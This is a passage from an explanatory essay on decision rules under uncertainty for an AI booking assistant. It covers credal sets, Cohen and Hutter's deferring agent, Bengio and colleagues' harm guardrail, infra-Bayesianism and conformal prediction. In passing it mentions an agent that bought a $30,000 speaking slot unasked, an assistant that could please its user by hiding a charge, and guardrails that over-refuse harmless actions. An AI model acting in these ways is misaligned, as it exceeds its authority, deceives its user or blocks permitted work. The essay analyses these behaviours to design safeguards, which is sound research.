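Maxmin and its rivals lead to different choices when k = 20 and c = 10. Across the family of curves, booking is then worth between −10 and 30, asking is worth between −2 and 22, and doing nothing is always worth 0. Under maxmin, Rob does nothing because that option has the highest minimum value.

*E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Here it permits all three actions. Doing nothing is best when m is below about −15.3, asking is best from there up to about −4.7, and booking is best above that.

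*Maximality*, associated with the statistician Peter Walley, forbids an action only if some single alternative is better under every distribution. If c rises to 13, asking is not the best option under any curve, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality still permits it, because asking beats booking under the lowest curves and beats doing nothing under the highest.

Both rules can leave Rob with several permitted actions and no way to choose among them. That may accurately describe indecision, but a program has to do something, so its designer must add a tie-break. One obvious option is to have Rob ask the principal.

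Another approach gives a weight w to an action's lowest expected utility and 1 − w to its highest. Booking then scores 30 − 40w, asking scores 22 − 24w, and doing nothing scores 0. Rob books if w is below 1/2, asks if w is between 1/2 and 11/12, and does nothing if w is above 11/12. A designer can therefore make Rob less pessimistic by lowering w, without shrinking the credal set, but also has to justify the choice of w.

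Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed another alternative in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). The agent assigns a probability to each distribution in the set and calculates an action's expected utility under each. It then converts these expected utilities to a scale on which losses count for more than equal gains, and averages them. Suppose Rob thinks the lowest and highest curves equally likely and ignores the rest. Booking is worth −10 or 30, and asking −2 or 22. Both average 10, but asking varies less, so even a slight aversion to this kind of uncertainty makes Rob ask, while a strong aversion makes it do nothing.

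Unlike maxmin, the smooth rule does not depend only on the worst curve, but it needs probabilities that advocates of credal sets doubt Rob can supply.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

So far Rob has made a single decision with a set it was given. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that builds its own set, learns over an unlimited series of decisions, and can defer to a mentor, such as its principal.

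The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinite. Each one gives probabilities for what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will receive, after any sequence of events. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a chosen share β.
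2. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model in that set. It picks the plan for which this figure is highest, and calls the figure its pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model at random according to the weights, draws a model of the mentor in the same way, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor's result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

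For example, suppose Rob has four theories of Alice's taste, with weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If β is 0.9, the first two theories cover only 80%, so Rob adds the third and stops at 95%. It plans for the worst case among those three and ignores the fourth.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own plans eventually do at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened, such as a purchase above $10,000. For any such event, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody told it that the event would be bad.

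The proof uses an altered copy of the true world-model that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. Before the event occurs, both models fit the data equally well, so the altered one never loses weight relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the altered model stays in the agent's set. Any plan that would cause the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers.

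The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the doctored model's prior weight. If w is one in a million, the agent needs a β of 0.99999999 for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true model and its doctored copies gain weight before the agent takes over.

The startup founder whose agent bought a $30,000 speaking slot would have benefited from such a rule. But the theorems depend on strong assumptions. Most importantly, the agent's models must include both the true world and the mentor's actual way of choosing. A program must also be able to recognise the event within set limits on time and memory, and the observed rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The performance results hold only in the limit and do not establish how long the agent takes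 to match its mentor. In general, no computer could do the calculations in a reasonable time.

The safety result applies to good events as well as bad ones. A Rob that has never booked a hotel with a pool would have to leave the first such booking to Alice.

### Bounding the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set for a narrower purpose. Another system proposes actions, and a guardrail rejects any whose probability of harm might be too high. The theories in the set can differ on how the world works and on how to interpret an ambiguous definition of harm.

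Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others may outweigh the correct member. If it uses the highest estimate, it can never underestimate the harm, but it may have to follow a member whose theory is absurd. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit the committee to plausible theories.

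Their main result does not require the observations to be independent of each other. Rank the theories by their current probability. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.1 and the weights from the earlier example, the third theory stays because 15% is more than a tenth of 95%. The fourth drops out because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%. The result states that if

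α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm in the set is never below the true probability, at any time and for any action.

If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.00005. The set could then include theories with a probability of less than one in ten thousand, and any one of them could rule out an action. When the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, a simpler bound holds after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't specify how many.

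Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options. The episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a certain level, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected little, and explosions were frequent. At middling values, taking the highest of the theories' estimates performed much like taking their Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so it had no clear advantage in this test.

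The set did have an advantage on another problem. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts only that someone will *record* harm. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two, and an average might give more weight to the wrong one. If α is small enough, the set very probably keeps both. An agent that could please Alice by hiding a charge from her would then still have to account for a theory under which hiding it is harmful.

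### When no model is exactly right

The guarantees of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio and colleagues require the truth to be one of the agent's theories. This is hard to satisfy for an assistant, because the principal is at least as complicated as the assistant and is also learning about it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the difficulty for two players who learn about each other. A strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may not itself belong to that class. So if Alice's behaviour is within the range that Rob considers, Rob's behaviour may be outside the range that Alice considers.

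Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel since 2020, relaxes the requirement by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a stream of bits in which every other bit is zero and the rest could be anything. The corresponding hypothesis is the credal set of all distributions with that property. For Rob, a hypothesis might state that Alice dislikes noisy hotels and leave the rest of her taste open. It is true if she dislikes noisy hotels, however complicated her other preferences are.

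Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, turn this into a learning problem. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action. In each round the agent acts, and nature picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that action, possibly a different one each time and possibly in response to the agent's past behaviour. Let V* be the maxmin value that an agent could secure if it knew the true hypothesis. The agent's regret after T rounds is

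T × V* − (its expected total reward).

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options whose results follow credal sets. For a large class of these problems, regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound and extended the theory to tasks with several steps. If several hypotheses are true, the agent will in the long run do at least about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. This is a more modest aim than matching the best action in hindsight, which can be impossibly slow to learn in such environments.

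Computation remains an obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that can be solved efficiently, in which rewards and constraints are linear and the actions and outcomes each form a ball. They also showed that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would give efficient methods for many other problems thought to be intractable.

Infra-Bayesianism also changes how an agent learns from evidence. Diffractor illustrates why with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible sets of payoffs, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

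| | Coin shows tails | Coin shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" |
| Reverse heads | 0.5 for either | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" |

Before the toss, the best plan is to always say "tails". It yields 0.5 on average under Copy and 0.75 under Reverse heads, so at least 0.5 either way. Matching the coin yields 1 under Copy but only 0.25 under Reverse heads. If the coin then shows heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen no longer has a reason to stick with "tails", because both answers could earn 0 and so look equally bad.

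To prevent this, an infra-Bayesian agent records what it would have earned under each hypothesis if the coin had landed the other way, which is 0.5 under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse heads. With these amounts included, "tails" is again worth at least 0.5 and "heads" only 0.25, so the agent follows its plan. A hypothesis therefore becomes a set of pairs, each containing a distribution and a number for the branches that the evidence has ruled out. Without this record, maxmin agents can also refuse free information, so they may not ask questions.

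*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. It tests the agent on a choice between two options that paid off 30% and 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the 70% option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to whether its world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that thought only 1% of worlds were risky.

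The Bayesian agent in that comparison had a prior that was almost exactly backwards. With the correct prior, it did just as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. The experiment supports using a credal set when the designer could be badly wrong about the risk, but not when the designer has a reasonable estimate of it.

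### Elga's argument that imprecise agents pass up sure gains

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, bases his case for precise probabilities on two bets offered to an agent one after the other. With Chandler's payoffs, the example might apply to Rob as follows. Alice might go to a conference. A non-refundable conference pass is worth 15 to her if she goes and −10 if she doesn't. A non-refundable concert ticket for the same evening is worth −10 to her if she goes to the conference and 15 if she doesn't. If Rob buys both, Alice is 5 better off either way.

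Suppose Rob's probabilities that she will go range from 20% to 80%. The pass has a worst-case expected value of 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 = −5, and so does the concert ticket. Following the maxmin rule and considering each offer separately, Rob turns both down and misses the certain gain of 5 from buying both. An agent with a single probability would always buy at least one, because the pass is worth buying if that probability is above 40% and the ticket is worth buying if it is below 60%.

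Chandler objects that Elga values each bet as if it were the only one, although the agent knows it will be offered both. A maxmin Rob that looks ahead avoids the problem. If it has bought the concert ticket, adding the pass turns a possible loss into a sure gain of 5, so it will buy the pass. If it has declined the ticket, it will also decline the pass and end up with 0. Knowing this, it buys the ticket. Chandler also proves that at least one rule for credal sets satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though the most permissive rules do not.

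Elga would reject this defence because he thinks an agent that cares only about expected payoffs has no reason to let its decision about the second bet depend on whether it took the first. For a maxmin agent, however, the first bet changes what the second is worth, just as a bet on yellow changes the worth of a bet on blue. The two sides disagree about whether hedging against unknown probabilities is rational, and expected utility theory and Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions differ on the same question.

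In *Should Subjective Probabilities be Sharp?* (2014), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (2013), tries to avoid Elga's argument by treating imprecise probabilities as a case of vagueness. Sud, in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (2013), finds an acceptable rule that handles Elga's two bets, but then constructs a longer series of choices that is harder for agents with imprecise probabilities to get right.

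Looking ahead works only if the agent can see both offers. An assistant with no memory between tasks would consider the pass and the ticket separately and turn both down. Designers who use maxmin therefore need to apply it to an agent's whole policy rather than to each purchase separately.

Precise agents can also lose money in ways that imprecise ones avoid. Brittany Gelb describes such a case in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). Bob faces two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the right answers and Bob's, picks which question to ask. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he thinks the bet is favourable. But he has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega can pick one he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.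 An agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might pick the question refuses to bet. Bob could do the same if his model allowed Omega's choice to depend on his answers, though Gelb regards that as an odd view of cause and effect.

### Who decides how large the set is

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the credal set comes from a person's choices, so it reflects both what they know and how much they dislike not knowing. Rob could not check such a set against records of past bookings. An infra-Bayesian designer instead writes down the constraints that the world might satisfy. Others derive the set from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), for example, infers it from several training sets that may come from different distributions. For Rob, these could be the bookings of different users.

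Wherever the set comes from, someone has to decide how much it includes. With c = 10 in the hotel example, Rob books if k is 4, asks if it is 10 and does nothing if it is 20. The shape of the set matters too. With the family of tilted lines, the worst-case value is about −6.7 for booking and 7.2 for asking, before the cost of asking, so Rob would do nothing at c = 10. Alice is unlikely to have an opinion about k, so the designer's choice largely determines what Rob does, and that choice can be as arbitrary as picking a prior.

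Cohen and Hutter, like Bengio and colleagues, offer a partial answer by tying the size of the set to a chance of failure the designer will accept. However, both groups build their sets from a prior, so a Bayesian can ask why an agent should use its weights on theories to choose the set and then ignore those weights. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to limit excessive caution. Some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still count harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

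A set can also be too small. Suppose Rob has four theories, with weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which put the value of a booking at 50, 20, 5 and −1,000. With β = 0.9, the set contains only the first three, so Rob expects a value of at least 5 in the worst case and books. If Rob instead averaged over all four theories, the expected utility would be −18.25 and Rob would not book. Worst-case planning is more reckless here because it ignores a 5% chance of disaster. Raising β to 0.96 would bring in the fourth theory, but also every other theory of similar weight, and Rob would then have to avoid anything that goes badly under any of them.

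## The case for prediction sets with coverage guarantees

The quality of a credal set depends on the designer's judgement of how much doubt to put into it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces that judgement with data from past cases. The designer picks an error rate, such as 10%, and the data determine how large the prediction sets must be to miss the truth no more often than that. The method needs no prior and works with any predictor, even an inaccurate one.

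### From 19 past stays to an interval

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a predictor and some past cases that the predictor did not see in training. Suppose Rob's predictor estimates how much a guest will value a stay, and 19 guests have since reported what their stays were worth. Rob scores each stay, giving higher scores to worse predictions. Here the score can be the shortfall, which is the predicted value minus the actual value. If the predicted value was 30 and the actual value was 5, the score is 25.

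Rob then sorts the scores and takes the 18th smallest as its threshold. As Hullman and colleagues explain, with n scores and an error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 scores and a 10% error rate, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Say the 18th smallest score is 40, and Rob predicts that Alice's hotel will be worth 10 to her. The prediction set contains every value of U that would give a score of 40 or less, so U must be at least −30. Since U cannot exceed 60, the set runs from −30 to 60.

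The guarantee depends on the 20 cases being exchangeable. If they are, the score for Alice's stay, which Rob doesn't know yet, is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The set misses the true U only if her score is above the 18th smallest of the other 19, which would rank it 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10% (slightly less if scores can tie).

This argument holds however poor the predictor is. A predictor that guessed at random would also reach 90% coverage, but its scores would be so large that its sets would rule out very little. With fewer than nine past cases, however, Rob can guarantee a 10% error rate only by including every possible value.

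The 10% is also an average over the past cases Rob might have drawn. If its 19 guests happened to be easy to please, the threshold will be too low for later guests. If cases are independent, a threshold set from 19 scores has about an 8% chance of covering less than 80% of future stays. More data makes this less likely, and the typical gap between actual and intended coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

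### What a cautious agent can do with a set

A calibrated forecast is enough for an agent that wants the best average result. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, looked for the kind of agent that needs a prediction set instead. Their answer is an agent that maximises its value at risk. For an error rate α, the value at risk of an action a is the largest v for which

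P(u(a, Y) ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the unknown outcome. If Rob's flat curve for U is correct and α is 10%, booking has a value at risk of −30.

No finite amount of data can secure such a floor in every individual case without further assumptions, so Kiyani and colleagues average over cases. For each case x, the agent chooses an action a(x) and a floor ν(x), which they call a utility certificate. It seeks the highest average floor that its utility will meet often enough:

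maximise E[ν(X)] subject to P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

For error rates below one half, an agent that knows only a case's prediction set and the set's coverage should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. This rule is provably minimax optimal, which means that no other rule does better when each faces the distribution that is worst for it among those the coverage guarantee allows.

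To see why, suppose the truth always turns out to be the member of the set that is worst for whatever action the agent takes. The coverage guarantee allows this, since coverage is then 100%, so no rule can guarantee more than the highest worst-case utility available from any action. The worst-case rule achieves at least that much whenever the set contains the truth. The distributions that satisfy the coverage guarantee form a credal set, so this is maxmin again, with value at risk in place of expected utility.

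An agent that knows the whole distribution might seem to lose something by reducing it to a set. Kiyani and colleagues prove that it need not. Take any policy with its floors, and for each case collect the outcomes in which the chosen action meets the floor:

C(x) = { y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x) }.

This set contains the truth exactly when the floor holds, so it has the required coverage. Applying the worst-case rule to it gives a floor at least as high as the original. So no policy does better than worst-case choice over the best prediction sets.

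That result depends on fitting the set to the decision. Under Rob's flat curve, the intervals from −40 to 50 and from −30 to 60 both have 90% coverage. The second is better for deciding whether to book, because its worst stay is worth −30 instead of −40. The first is better for deciding whether to cancel an existing booking, because the most Alice could lose by canceling is 50 instead of 60. A calibrated forecast would work for both decisions. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether any single method could work for many risk-averse users with different utilities.

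### Where to spend the errors

The best sets vary in coverage from case to case. Suppose guests like half of the hotels Rob considers 80% of the time, and the other half 50% of the time. A hotel they like is worth 10, one they dislike −10, and no booking 0. If Rob had to keep errors to 10% within each group, it could never book without asking. If the limit applies only overall, Rob can book every hotel in the first group, and be wrong 20% of the time there, but none in the second. The average floor rises from 0 to 5, but all the disappointed guests are ones Rob booked into hotels in the first group.

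Kiyani and colleagues show that a single number β controls the best allocation. Write θ(x, t) for the highest floor that any action can meet with probability t in case x. The agent gives each case the coverage t that maximises

θ(x, t) + βt,

so β acts as a reward for coverage. Raising it makes the sets more cautious, and the designer adjusts it until the average coverage is 1 − α.

Because the objective averages floors rather than results, it can favour strange policies. A case with no coverage counts at the highest possible utility. Suppose every booking Rob handles has the same flat curve from −40 to 60. The policy with the highest score then does nothing in 90% of cases and books in the other 10% with a floor of 60, which the stay will almost never reach. That policy's average floor is 6, while doing nothing every time scores 0.

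A real agent doesn't know the true distribution. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, therefore starts from any model that gives probabilities for the possible outcomes:

1. Treating the model's probabilities as correct, it works out the best action and the matching set for each value of β.
2. For a new case, it considers each possible outcome in turn. It adds the case to the n calibration cases as if that outcome were true, and finds the smallest β at which the sets contain the true outcome in at least 1 − α of the n + 1 cases.
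3. It keeps the outcome if the new case's own set contains it at that β.
4. It takes the action whose worst outcome among those it has kept is best.

If the cases are exchangeable, the final set has coverage of at least 1 − α, and the agent's utility meets the floor at least that often. Both guarantees hold even when the model's probabilities are wrong, though better probabilities raise the floor. This robustness is the main advantage over best response, which can go badly wrong if the forecasts are not calibrated.

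### Chest X-rays and films

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on a public collection of chest X-rays in four categories. They used 70% of the images to train a neural network, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. The utilities, which they drew up with AI assistance, were as follows:

| Action | If the lungs are normal | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
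| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine the patient | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Order more tests | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

They compared Risk-Averse Calibration with two kinds of alternative. The first adjusted the network's probabilities with a strengthened form of decision calibration, then chose the best response to them. The second applied the worst-case rule to conformal sets built with three existing scores.

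Best response had the highest average utility, but it took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. At an error rate of 2%, Risk-Averse Calibration took no action in less than 10% of those cases, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. It also had a higher average utility than the other set-based methods, and higher floors at every error rate.

Much of the difference between the worst-case rule and best response comes from the table of utilities. If the patient either is healthy or has COVID-19, best response takes no action until the probability of COVID-19 passes 43%. Few doctors would wait that long. If a missed case scored −90 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 6%, and best response would presumably miss far fewer patients. The experiment supports the worst-case rule when the utilities understate the harm of a mistake, but a defender of expected utility would correct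 the utilities instead.

The second experiment is closer to Rob's problem because the unknown is the user's taste. Kiyani and colleagues used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5, and trained a network to predict how a user would rate a film. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. Best response again had the highest average utility, but it often recommended films that the user had rated 1 or 2. At an error rate of 5%, Risk-Averse Calibration made 75% fewer of these mistakes, and its average utility was 15% lower.

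With these utilities, recommending a film has positive worst-case utility only if every rating in the set is 4 or 5, so users see fewer bad films but also miss some they would have enjoyed. The system could not ask users what they were in the mood for.

Value at risk, like a credal set that leaves out unlikely theories, does not reflect how large the losses are in the cases it excludes. If a booking is worth 20 with probability 95% and −1,000 with probability 5%, its value at risk at a 10% error rate is 20, so Rob would book, even though the expected utility is −31. In the published version of their paper, Kiyani and colleagues mention conditional value at risk, which reflects how bad the worst cases are, but leave it out of scope.

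### A robot that asks when it has more than one option

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a system that uses prediction sets to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

KnowNo turns the choice of the next step into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four candidate steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. The model's probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that step. Ren and colleagues used letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes it a poor guide to whether the step is right.

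The rest is split conformal prediction. The score for a past scenario is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, and the threshold determines the minimum confidence an option needs to enter the set. Suppose that minimum is 20%, and the model gives 62% to the plastic bowl, 25% to the metal one and little to anything else. The set then contains both bowls, so the robot asks a person which one is right. If only one option had met the minimum, the robot would have acted on it without asking.

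If the set contains the correct option, the robot either takes it or asks a person, who picks it. The robot therefore fails only when the set misses the correct option, so 90% coverage gives a success rate of at least 90%. This assumes that the person always answers correctly and that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios.

Ren and colleagues wanted the coverage guarantee to hold for the calibration data they had collected, not only on average over all the data they might have collected. They used 400 scenarios and made the threshold strict enough to reach the target coverage with 99% confidence. For a target of 90%, this means calibrating as if the target were about 93%.

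In a task with several steps, what the robot does at one step affects what it faces at the next, so Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case. They score it by the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step. If that lowest confidence passes the cutoff, so does the confidence at every other step. The robot can therefore apply the same cutoff at each step without seeing the later ones, and the success rate holds for the complete task.

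In tests with simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives. The tasks included ambiguous locations, quantities and human preferences. Ren and colleagues also show that if the model's confidences are the true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage produces smaller sets on average. But smaller sets do not necessarily lead to fewer or more useful questions. Unless the designer has marked several options as acceptable, KnowNo asks which bowl to use even when the choice is between two identical plastic ones, just as it does when one is plastic and the other metal.

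### Calibrating the decision itself

A prediction set can contain uncertainty that makes no difference to the decision. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by leaving out the set and adjusting how bold the agent is. Their setting is a single number λ, with higher values for bolder behaviour. After each decision, the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting by

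λ(next) = λ + η(ε − ℓ),

where ε is the average loss the designer will accept and η controls the size of the steps.

For example, Rob could book without asking whenever it thinks the chance that Alice will approve is above 1 − λ. Suppose ε = 0.1, η = 0.05, and the loss is 1 if she regrets a booking and 0 otherwise. Each regretted booking then lowers λ by 0.045 and every other decision raises it by 0.005, so one regret offsets nine decisions without regret.

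Lekeufack and colleagues prove that after t decisions the average loss is at most

ε + [ (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K ] / t.

Here λ₁ is the starting value of λ, and λ_safe is a setting cautious enough to bring the average loss down to ε within K steps. In the example, Rob always asks once λ reaches 0, so λ_safe is 0 and K is 1. If Rob starts at λ = 0.3, Alice will regret at most 20% of its first 70 decisions and at most 11% of its first 700.

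The proof makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so they need not be exchangeable. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses each case to make Rob err, because λ records the running total of losses. A high average loss would push λ far down, but λ cannot fall much below λ_safe, where the losses are too small to push it further.

In a simulation with recorded pedestrians, a robot using this method crossed a busy area faster than one using an earlier conformal method. The robot using this method avoided collisions when η was large enough for it to adapt quickly, but not when η was close to zero.

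Two of the conditions are hard for Rob to meet. It needs a safe fallback, and asking Alice is one only when she is available. It also needs to observe the loss after every decision. If Alice doesn't complain about bad hotels, Rob will count them as successes and ask less often until it stops asking at all. Even with honest feedback, λ rises whenever the regret rate is below 10%, so Rob tends to make as many errors as it is allowed.

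### A chatbot that has asked enough

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of guarantee to clarifying questions. In the experiment, a user asks a chatbot a question, and a language model rates the question's clarity from 0 to 1. If the rating is above a threshold, the chatbot answers. If not, the chatbot asks for clarification and adds the reply to the question, and the language model rates it again. Calibration sets the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, the question is unambiguous when the chatbot answers.

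They used 316 conversations from ClariQ, a dataset of ambiguous questions and clarifications, half for calibration and half for testing. They edited the conversations so that equal numbers needed zero, one, two or three clarifications. With 158 calibration conversations and a target of 90%, the threshold has to be high enough for the chatbot to ask enough questions in at least 144 of them.

On the test conversations, the success rate stayed close to or above the target across the range of targets tried. The chatbot asked more questions as the target rose, but it did not always ask the maximum number. The second finding matters because the guarantee does not prevent excessive asking, and a chatbot that always asked three questions would satisfy any target.

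### Two rules for the same set

KnowNo asks a question when its prediction set has several members, while Kiyani and colleagues' agent takes the action with the best worst-case outcome. These rules lead to opposite choices in the hotel example, so the proof that the second is optimal does not justify KnowNo's questions.

Rob's prediction set at a 10% error rate runs from −30 to 60. The worst result of booking is −30. The worst result of asking is −c, because Alice may say no and Rob will have interrupted her for nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0. Under the worst-case rule, Rob therefore does nothing for any c above zero, however small. Under KnowNo's rule, he would ask however large c is, because the set contains both values at which Alice would say yes and values at which she would say no.

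Changing the error rate doesn't make the worst-case agent ask. Asking replaces every negative value of U with 0 and then subtracts c. Its value at risk is therefore that of booking or that of doing nothing, whichever is higher, minus c:

| Error rate | Booking | Doing nothing | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | 0 | −c |
| 30% | −10 | 0 | −c |
| 45% | 5 | 0 | 5 − c |

This holds for any distribution of U. An agent that maximises expected utility would give up as much as 8 for Alice's answer, but an agent that maximises value at risk would give up nothing for it.

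The result changes if Rob has to choose between two hotels. Suppose Alice wants either hotel A or hotel B. The right one is worth 10 to her, the wrong one −10, and no booking 0. If Rob's set contains both possibilities, booking either hotel could yield −10, while asking yields 10 − c whatever she answers. Under the worst-case rule, Rob now asks whenever c is below 10.

Asking raises the worst case only if every answer Alice might give leads to something better than the safe alternative. "A or B?" meets this condition, but "Shall I book this?" doesn't, because a "no" leaves Rob where it would have been anyway. The microwave case is like the choice between two hotels, since the person wants one of the bowls heated. In the X-ray experiment, ordering more tests scores at least 4 for every condition, while every other action scores 2 or less for at least one condition. An agent that cannot rule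 out any condition therefore orders the tests. However, the table sets the value of testing in advance instead of deriving it from what the tests might find.

The rule "ask when the set has several members" therefore needs its own defence. KnowNo defends it by appealing to the aim of completing the task. A robot that stops has failed, just like one that heats the wrong bowl, so asking is the only way to be sure of success when two options remain. For Rob, this would mean treating a good stay that Alice misses as a failure. Even then, the rule makes sense only if a question is always less of a burden than a mistake, because the rule does not depend on c.

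### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set gives no indication of which members are more likely. The choice between hotels A and B shows how much this can matter. Suppose Rob builds each set to hold at least 90% of the probability:

| Chance that Alice wants A | Prediction set | Worst-case rule asks if c is below | Expected utility asks if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
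| 50% | A and B | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | A and B | 10 | 6 |
| 85% | A and B | 10 | 3 |
| 95% | A | Never asks | 1 |

The limit under expected utility falls steadily as Rob grows more confident. Under the worst-case rule, it stays at 10 until B drops out of the set, and then Rob stops asking.

Someone who receives only the set has to decide how to use it. Hullman and colleagues list several ways people might do this: form their own view first and check whether the set contains it, treat all the members as equally likely, or plan for the worst one. No single way is best for someone who only wants the best average result. Someone who already knows how the outcomes depend on the features of each case would learn nothing from the set.

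Kiyani and colleagues' theorem partly answers this objection by identifying the best use of a set for an agent that cares about value at risk. Hullman and colleagues accept that such caution may be reasonable in medicine, but they do not accept that it suits every decision. Risk-Averse Calibration also uses the probabilities, before discarding them, to help determine which outcomes the set can leave out and therefore how high the floor will be.

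An agent that has those probabilities could use them directly to maximise expected utility. The case for the prediction set is strongest when the model's confidences are too unreliable for that but there are many past cases. This might be true of a booking service that has thousands of customers and uses a language model that often assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

Hullman and colleagues also suggest that a designer could fix the lowest acceptable utility and seek the highest coverage, instead of fixing the coverage and seeking the highest utility. Alice may find a minimum utility easier to specify than an error rate. If the lowest utility she would accept were −10, booking without asking would meet her standard 70% of the time. Doing nothing would always meet it, and so would asking, provided c is no more than 10. If Rob then chose between those two by expected utility, it would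 ask.

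## How far the guarantees hold in use

Best response is optimal for an agent whose forecasts are fully calibrated, while an agent whose forecasts carry no information can only plan for the worst outcome. Real forecasts fall in between, and Kiyani and colleagues worked out what an agent should do when its forecasts pass some calibration tests but not others.

Each test is a function h that gives a weight to every possible forecast. A forecaster f passes the test if

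E[ h(f(X)) × (Y − f(X)) ] = 0,

where X is the information about a case, f(X) is the forecast and Y is what happens. The difference Y − f(X) is the forecast's error, so the weighted errors have to average zero. If h is 1 everywhere, the test checks only that the forecasts are right on average over all cases. If h is 1 for forecasts above 75% and 0 for the rest, it checks only the confident ones. A forecaster that passes every possible test is fully calibrated.

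Knowing which tests the forecaster passes lets the agent rule out some realities. A reality is a function q that gives, for each forecast, how often the event really happens. The set Q of remaining realities contains every q for which

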